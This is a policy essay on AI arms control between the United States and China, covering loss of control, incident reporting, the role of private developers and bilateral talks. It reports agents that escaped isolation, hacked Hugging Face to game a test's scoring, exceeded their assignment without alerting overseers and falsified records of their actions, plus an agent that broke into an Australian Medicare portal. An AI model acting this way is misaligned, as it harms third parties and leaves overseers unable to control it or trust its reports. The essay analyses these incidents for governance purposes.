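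Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. This is less true of smaller accidents, because the hazard is shared only if the harm is likely to cross borders. If a company has to stop training for a month because its agents damaged its own network, for example, its competitors gain a month.

Even then, rivals may take too few precautions. Suppose a country must give up 10 points to take a precaution, which prevents an accident that has a 10% chance of happening and would make the country and its rival lose 80 points each. The precaution saves the country 8 points on average, so a government that considers only its own losses will not take it. But if both countries take it, each gives up 10 points and saves 16 on average, because each also avoids the harm from the other's accident. Countries can therefore still need to negotiate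 over a shared hazard, and a threat to punish carelessness might help.

### Three hard cases

One way to separate hazards from stability problems is to ask whether the danger would remain if the rival governments trusted each other completely.

If an AI system escaped control in one country and copied itself onto computers abroad, every government would want to find and delete the copies. But the country where it escaped might hesitate to seek help, because it might have to reveal a good deal about its best model. Rendall and colleagues also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. If one of them accepted, other states would face a threat from that government as well as the hazard from the AI system.

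If one country's AI system attacked a rival's power grid without orders, trust between the two governments would remove the risk of war, but the rival would still have lost power. The rival could announce that it will retaliate for any attack from the other country's territory, whether or not the government ordered it. This would give the other government a reason to supervise its AI developers, but also a reason to conceal an accident.

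When a government mistakes an AI system's behaviour for a deliberate attack, most of the danger comes from mistrust. This is a problem of crisis stability because leaders respond to what they believe happened. A truthful explanation might not calm them, since a government that had attacked deliberately could also blame its AI. Records of what the system did would make the explanation more convincing, but they might expose valuable secrets.

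### The Hugging Face incident

Something close to an attack that nobody ordered happened in July 2026, though it involved two companies rather than two states. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of how well the company's models could hack. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack.

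Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. The agents had found a way to generate correct answers without doing the hacking, but they expected the scoring system to check their methods. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were looking for solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack did not improve their results because the scoring system did not check how they got their answers.

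People had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and continued anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can act across organizational boundaries without instruction.

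The evidence has some limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The team also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise. METR did not check OpenAI's own report.

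The incident shows much less about superintelligence. The agents were running with reduced safeguards and seem to have been trying only to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents often got in one another's way, and OpenAI writes that they were "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Hugging Face's security team contained the attack, and OpenAI later shut down the model that had led it. People lost control of the agents for some days but regained it by fairly ordinary means. This is little evidence of whether people could stop a system far more capable than themselves.

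Some details of the incident are still worrying. Agents working on a narrow task began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group, a small example of how an AI system with a harmless goal might seek power. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, so supervisors cannot assume these records are accurate. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Nobody can know from a single incident whether there will be another warning, but it would be unwise to plan on one.

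### A race with three risks

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks: a country may lose the race, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of what they build. Defeat and war are familiar from earlier arms races, but Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as new.

Their explanation of how this could happen starts with training. Developers reward a model for results, and a capable model may find unintended ways to earn the reward. OpenAI found something like this in a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the July attack. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during the run, and the training then reinforced them. A superintelligent system trained this way could be dangerous without being hostile, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with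 nobody able to switch the system off.

Rendall and his co-authors do not claim this will happen. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to humanity's survival or that they pose none.

They think a race would make loss of control more likely, partly because it would leave less time and money for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A race would also make rivals less willing to do this research together, and its secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there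 is a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead.

Katzke and Futerman add that the usual case for racing implies that losing control would be catastrophic. If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it could also threaten the state that built it. The case also depends on a sudden leap in capability, when the risk of losing control is theoretically highest. But doubts that AI would give one state a decisive advantage offer less reassurance about loss of control. James Fearon may be right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power, but a runaway system could still do enormous harm with a new pathogen.

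Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of misalignment is a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. A model by Armstrong and colleagues gives him some support, since in it the leading team takes more precautions when its lead is large. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war and that Washington would care enough about safety to give up some of its lead. The plan also requires a lead long enough to allow for that safety work, and a few months may not be enough.

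### Whether misalignment is a job for scientists

A sceptic could accept all this and still want to keep misalignment out of talks between nuclear powers. OpenAI traced the July incident partly to technical faults, such as training that reinforced cheating and tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop. It responded with stricter isolation, closer monitoring and changes to training. The sceptic would argue that arms control diplomats lack expertise in these subjects, and that misalignment should be left to scientists and standards bodies, much as aircraft safety is left to engineers. On this view, adding misalignment to nuclear talks would only expose it to disputes about Taiwan or missile defence.

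Supporters of talks can reply that the technical problem is tied to the rivalry, because safety work takes time. In July, OpenAI said it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A developer with a rival close behind will find such a slowdown harder to accept, and so will its government. A standards body can specify how to test a dangerous model, but it cannot make a country's rival wait the extra months needed to run the tests.

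An accident can also start a crisis. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI announced its role five days later. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. A defence ministry that found a similar intruder in its missile warning network during a crisis would tell its generals, who might act before learning who was responsible.

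The July incident is better evidence that an accident could start a crisis than that racing causes accidents. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI does not blame competition, and a company with no competitors could make the same mistake.

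The sceptic is right that scientists should do the technical work, but they cannot make two governments slow down, or assure one that the other did not order an attack.

### What rivals can safely share

Some of the technical work is already international. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-authors. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between Western and Chinese academics, have produced several consensus statements. At the Venice meeting, participants identified verification as a possible subject for joint research. They can work out what an agreement would need, although they cannot commit their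 governments to anything.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways such cooperation could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They consider these risks in four areas.

| Area | Example | A main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much compute a training run used | Revealing how data centres work and how their owners protect them |
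| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Standards that favour one country's companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Use of the cluster to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what models can do | Revealing techniques that get better results from a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. A method for verifying a fact about a training run need not improve the model, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because a good test must bring out everything a model can do. For example, researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A joint test of whether AI could attack a country's power grid might also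 require the country to explain how its grid works.

Some topics within the riskier areas are safer. Bucknall and his co-authors think rivals could compare methods for testing the systems that monitor and control AI without the same risks as testing the models themselves. This would have been useful in July, because OpenAI had to improve its monitoring to find all the behaviour that had led to the attack. A common definition of an AI incident would also help if it specified what a company should report, to whom and how quickly.

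Rendall and colleagues most want states to share methods of alignment themselves, which are not among the four areas. They argue that if one state learns how to align superintelligence, it should tell the others, which are likely to adopt the method. As a precedent, they cite the American decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of electronic locks for nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons.

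Alignment methods may be harder to separate from the systems they control. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. This makes models both safer and more useful, so a developer who shares an improvement to the method may help a competitor. A method that made models safer but slower to build would help competitors less, but a state in a close race might not adopt it. The best candidates for sharing are methods that add little expense or delay and do not make a model more capable, and nobody knows how much of alignment research will meet those conditions.

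### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

Loss of control may be new, but earlier arms races also involved shared hazards, and Washington and Moscow negotiated about one of them. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, they agreed on measures to prevent an accident from starting a nuclear war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that even with elaborate precautions, a technical malfunction, human error, misinterpreted incident or unauthorized act could have led to disaster.

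The United States and the Soviet Union kept their work on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war separate from the bargaining over missiles. A negotiating history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes one group that worked on how to exchange information after a nuclear incident and another on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The SALT delegations sent the two draft agreements to their governments. Neither side had to give up weapons to reach these agreements, and the governments signed both on 30 September 1971, the year before they signed the ABM Treaty.

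The accidents agreement contains three main commitments. Each country promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, though it could decide what was necessary. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Finally, each promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory toward the other.

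The agreement did not provide for inspections. It needed them less than a limit on missiles would have, because a country that had lost control of a weapon would usually want to say so before the other side drew its own conclusions. The agreement also lasted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that the two governments later signed a further understanding on it in the commission that reviewed the SALT treaties. In the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), they again named misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident as possible causes of nuclear war.

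An AI version could similarly commit governments to maintaining safeguards against AI systems acting without authorization, warning each other if one escaped or entered a foreign network, and asking for an explanation before treating an intrusion as an attack. They would not have to agree on whether superintelligence is possible or reveal how their best models work. The existing duty to report signs of interference with warning systems nearly covers an AI agent that breaks into one.

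But notification would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In 1971 the warheads belonged to the two governments, whose armed forces tracked them under strict procedures. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Until then, neither OpenAI nor the US government could have warned anyone over a hotline. A promise to report AI accidents immediately would achieve little without monitoring that can detect them, and most of that monitoring would have to happen inside private companies.

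## Private AI developers and talks between states

In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other every January what changes they planned to make to their arsenals. Each government owned the weapons it was describing. The US government could not give China a similar account of frontier AI from its own records, because private companies own the models, decide when to train the next one and usually know first what it can do.

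### What a government cannot promise

A president can order a bomber squadron to stand down, but needs a law, a contract or persuasion to stop a company's training run. A government may also be unable to report an accident because the company has not noticed it or has not disclosed it. If officials cannot see what their own companies are doing, they cannot truthfully assure a rival that their side is complying with an agreement.

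If a government can only persuade companies to observe a limit, it has a weak basis for promising another state that they will. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a voluntary limit, the chance that all six would do so would be only 53%. In practice, the first company to break the limit would give the others a reason to follow.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Talks between states directly address only the second. Even if Beijing agreed to slow down, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google.

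Governments can make promises to each other about privately owned AI if they have laws that bind the owners. They agree on fishing quotas for boats they do not own because they have such laws, but most of the equivalent laws for frontier AI do not yet exist.

### How far each state can direct its companies

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the US government has only limited influence over its AI industry, which could resist costly protective measures if it saw no need for them. The government has more power where it can use an existing law. For example, it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China over the objections of Nvidia, which sells most of them. But no federal law requires a licence to train a model. Officials review some models for security risks, but Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that neither the framework for these reviews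 nor the government's evaluations are public. Chinese officials therefore cannot tell how much the US government knows about these models.

Beijing can stop a company more easily than Washington can. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. But those rules exempt models not offered to the public in China, so officials would not necessarily learn from the assessments about a dangerous system inside a laboratory. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

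Each side could also misjudge the other because the two systems differ. American officials who assume that Beijing controls its companies may treat an intrusion by a Chinese company's agent as an act of state. Chinese officials may dismiss Washington's claim that it cannot control OpenAI as an excuse. Companies cannot easily dispel such suspicions. Chatham House notes that they may struggle to guarantee that their products are independent of their home governments when those governments seek to "weaponize" the private sector.

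### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password, and used this to read parts of internal files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

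Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
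| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. It found the breach only when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

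OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia because, Kwon said, it had wanted to understand more of the facts. Asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Even in a friendly country, the news then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

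The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 6 October Kwon apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An apology from a company executive was a reasonable response, since Australia and the United States are allies and the deputy prime minister called the breach relatively minor.

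### If the portal had belonged to a rival

Suppose the same agent had broken into a Chinese health ministry's server, and Chinese analysts had traced the intrusion to OpenAI in July. American officials could not have explained it, because OpenAI had not yet identified it. They could truthfully have denied knowing about it, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe them.

By mid-August OpenAI would have had an explanation, but sending it would have been difficult. In an email to the ministry, OpenAI would have had to admit to breaking into a foreign government's computer and describe a flaw that could still be exploited. Its lawyers might have wanted to consult the US government first, and intelligence officials might have preferred to keep the flaw for their own use. Beijing would probably have wanted the explanation to come from Washington, which would have had to vouch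 for company records it had not checked.

A break-in at a health statistics portal would be unlikely to start a crisis by itself. But the agent reached the portal by following a research question, and a different question might have led it to a more sensitive network.

The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents would help only if both governments agreed on what to report. Triolo told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to notify the other, and the Medicare breach fits that description. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The breach would go unreported under that standard, and the other government might discover it on its own.

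A low threshold has its own problem, because leaders who received a message about every incident might miss a serious one. OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Technical staff could handle the minor cases, while leaders heard immediately about anything that involved nuclear command systems.

A reporting deadline also does little without monitoring, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 48 hours of recording it, the Australian government would have heard by 14 August, still eight weeks after the breach happened. OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and it told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Its search for older incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, which other companies may not be willing to spend unless the law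 requires it.

### What companies have offered

Some AI companies have started to make proposals that resemble arms diplomacy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so, but he does not ask them to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

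Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with the same access as employees. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to slow down together. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

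Evaluators embedded in AI companies could help with the commitment problem if they also reported to a government, since officials would then know more about their own side. Beijing would have less reason to trust the evaluators, because American companies would have invited them in.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Musk's version would do little to reassure a rival state, because a model kept inside a company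 can still speed up the company's research or serve its government, and outsiders know less about it.

In July, 1,171 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They could inform governments there but could not commit them to anything.

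On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test its internal controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems the team or auditor finds. The companies are also to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as happened in Australia.

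The accord gives Washington little to offer in talks. It creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", though the text leaves room for later laws, as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* notes. American diplomats could tell Beijing what the companies had promised, but the accord would not give them a way to prove that the companies had kept those promises.

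Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable in a race, and it fits Amodei's later argument that companies need to slow down together. But a state that had relied on the pledge in negotiations would have lost it when the company changed its policy. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, required six months' notice of withdrawal.

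### Binding companies by law

The most direct way to bring companies into an agreement is for each state to legally require its own companies to comply. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

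*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, stop work if they find any, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure would make them stop. In other versions, developers would agree to pause together, or a single auditor would test several companies' models and all the companies would pause if one model failed. Only the strongest version, in which the law would require both the tests and the pause, would let a government promise another state that its companies would stop.

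Legislatures can refuse to pass the laws an international agreement requires, and even a willing legislature may act too slowly to keep up with the technology. A government could avoid promising more than it can deliver by legislating first, at least on incident reporting, which OpenAI says it would support.

### The chemical industry as an adviser

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is a useful precedent because private companies make many of the chemicals it covers for ordinary purposes. During the negotiations, industry representatives advised governments, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. This helped diplomats design checks that would not expose every trade secret. The treaty also requires each member state to pass laws binding people and companies on its territory, so companies had legal duties as well as an advisory role.

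Companies had commercial reasons to cooperate. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Vaynman and Volpe write that American chemical companies faced potential losses of $600 million a year, and damage to their reputations, if the treaty's rules shut them out of regulated markets.

AI companies could advise negotiators in a similar way, for example by hosting trial inspections of data centres. But they would have more to lose than chemical companies, which gave up very little when governments banned nerve gas. A limit on training would restrict an AI developer's main product. Governments also knew enough about chemical weapons, having made them, to judge the industry's advice. Governments depend much more on AI companies to tell them what a new model can do.

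### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They think that no single state can control AI, because too many others can develop it, and that a deal between two powers would leave out companies that may matter as much as states. Military systems might carry digital watermarks, run on distinct hardware and keep understandable records of their decisions. Members would supply advanced military AI only to buyers who adopted the same standards, and would impose stricter rules on outsiders.

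The proposal is partly modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until they granted it an exemption in 2008. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. For example, certified wood sells at a higher price, and diamond companies benefit from the 86 countries of the Kimberley Process carrying out customs checks that the companies could not do themselves. AI companies might similarly want military contracts or government help with compliance.

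A watermark can show that a system is military, but a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the watermark out. The proposal's commercial parallels do not solve this problem. Auditors would have to search civilian systems for unmarked weapons, which would bring back the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse.

Labelling military products would not restrain the development of frontier models either. Joint membership is the most useful part of the proposal for that purpose. Companies that signed an agreement on incidents alongside their governments would have their own obligations, and could not claim that diplomats had made promises without consulting them.

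### Whether companies should have so much influence

All these arrangements could give companies more power over the rules meant to restrain them. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some forms of governance would entrench the leading companies and make it harder for others to enter the market. An international team led by researchers in Dublin identified 27 patterns of industry influence over AI regulation and public debate, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026). Amodei writes that his company's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

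Companies have also influenced the rivalry that the talks would try to calm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors, including the article's writer. The article describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, is among the executives who have argued that America must win. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that this framing brings American companies patronage from their own government and potentially from others.

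On this account, companies act as power brokers who help persuade officials that a race exists, supply the technology for it and then advise on how to manage it. Their stake in the race is a strong reason for governments to employ their own testers before accepting a company's claims about what its models, or a rival's, can do. The companies' warnings may still be true, and some companies now want to slow down.

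Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, argue that a few companies should not set the direction of AI. This argument serves Beijing's interests, since the most influential companies in these debates are American, but it applies equally to Chinese companies. Excluding all companies from the talks would not remove their influence, because officials would still depend on what the companies chose to disclose. Governments could reduce that dependence by making disclosure a legal duty and asking companies for facts about incidents, monitoring and data centres, while keeping decisions about limits for themselves.

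## What has been proposed and what governments have agreed

Governments that want to set limits on AI themselves, rather than leave that to companies, still have to agree with their rivals on what to discuss. Advisers have been suggesting topics since at least 2021. Some propose discussing how AI could affect a nuclear crisis. Others propose discussing how capable frontier models should become, or how to handle accidents and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The subject largely determines who has to attend the talks.

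| Subject | Example of a proposal | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crises | A pledge not to hack each other's nuclear command systems | Military commanders and intelligence agencies |
| Frontier capability | Limits on large training runs | Regulators with power over AI companies and chips |
| Accidents and misuse | Warnings about AI agents that break into foreign networks | Cybersecurity agencies and the companies themselves |

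### Proposals about nuclear crises

The clearest proposal to use strategic stability talks came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress set up. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, later co-wrote the MAIM proposal. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) recommended that the United States discuss AI's impact on crisis stability in its Strategic Stability Dialogue with Russia and create an equivalent dialogue with China. It also called for the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

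The commission made this recommendation in a chapter on autonomous weapons and AI-enabled warfare. Its members worried about how armed forces would use AI, so the proposal is a precedent for adding military uses of AI to a nuclear agenda, but not for adding a company's training runs. The recommendation is also out of date, because the dialogue with Russia has stopped and the arms control consultations with China did not get beyond one round.

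Later proposals of this kind are narrower. Acton's pledge would cover hacking of nuclear forces and command systems, while Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang would restrict only what AI may do to those systems without human approval. Military and intelligence officials would have to carry out these promises, but diplomats could negotiate them in almost any forum those officials attended.

### Proposals about frontier capability and misuse

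Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison compared AI with nuclear weapons in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI privately when they met near San Francisco that November, with each explaining how he saw the risks and what his country was doing about the most dangerous applications. The leaders would then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and other experts. Kissinger and Allison did not suggest handing the subject to nuclear negotiators.

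Writers who worry about AGI are often vague about where governments should discuss it. CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to tell each other which AI projects they would disrupt, and Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's programmes. These ideas borrow heavily from nuclear strategy, but few proposals name strategic stability talks as the place to discuss AGI. Writers may doubt that the forum is suitable, or they may have thought more about what governments should agree than about who would negotiate it.

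Proposals about accidents and misuse require the fewest concessions from governments. A state loses little by helping to keep a powerful model away from terrorists, and it may protect itself by warning a rival about an escaped AI agent. These proposals include GCSP's reporting deadline for companies and the protocol against misuse that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised in May 2026.

### What Russia, China and the other nuclear powers want

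Russia has shown more interest in AI than in negotiating about it. Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Russia prefers to discuss military AI in the expert group on autonomous weapons, where the agenda is limited and any participant can block a decision.

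China wants a larger role for the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative calls for rules based on broad consensus, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains. Washington has avoided endorsing a UN-centred approach, and Donald Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, where he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral dialogue suits each government better than the other's preferred global arrangement.

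The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have done less as a group. Their joint statement of January 2022 on avoiding nuclear war did not mention AI. Later that year Britain, France and the United States told the treaty's other members that people would remain in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

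### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 meeting to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Washington regarded the meeting as specialized work on security risks, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change.

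The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement or project. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on chip exports. The Chinese complaint was indirectly about frontier development, because access to chips affects how capable a country's models can become. But Beijing was asking the United States to loosen a limit on China, while most arms control proposals would have both countries accept limits.

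In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had also agreed in principle to a second round of talks on AI, but they had not held it by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration at first showed little interest. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they mostly discussed trade. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI as a promising field for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecoms fraud and infectious diseases.

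AI became a more prominent topic when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, though the White House had not formally announced one. Trump told Fox News that he wanted guardrails and had talked about them with Xi, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

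Trump's reluctance follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. Earlier in the interview, he said that he had told Xi how far ahead the United States was, and that Xi had been "very surprised". Karl Mueller warns the leading state against overselling its AI, but Trump was talking mainly about electricity and industry rather than weapons, so the remark probably did little harm. Still, it shows that leaders discussing guardrails can also end up boasting about who is winning.

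Bessent described the planned talks in more practical terms, saying the "two AI superpowers" would discuss best practices and a protocol against access by non-state actors. That agenda would treat terrorists as a common enemy but would not address the competition between the two states.

### The Washington summit and the name

American and Chinese officials next discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

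Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Reuters reported a cooler response from Beijing, which said it valued Washington's use of the term.

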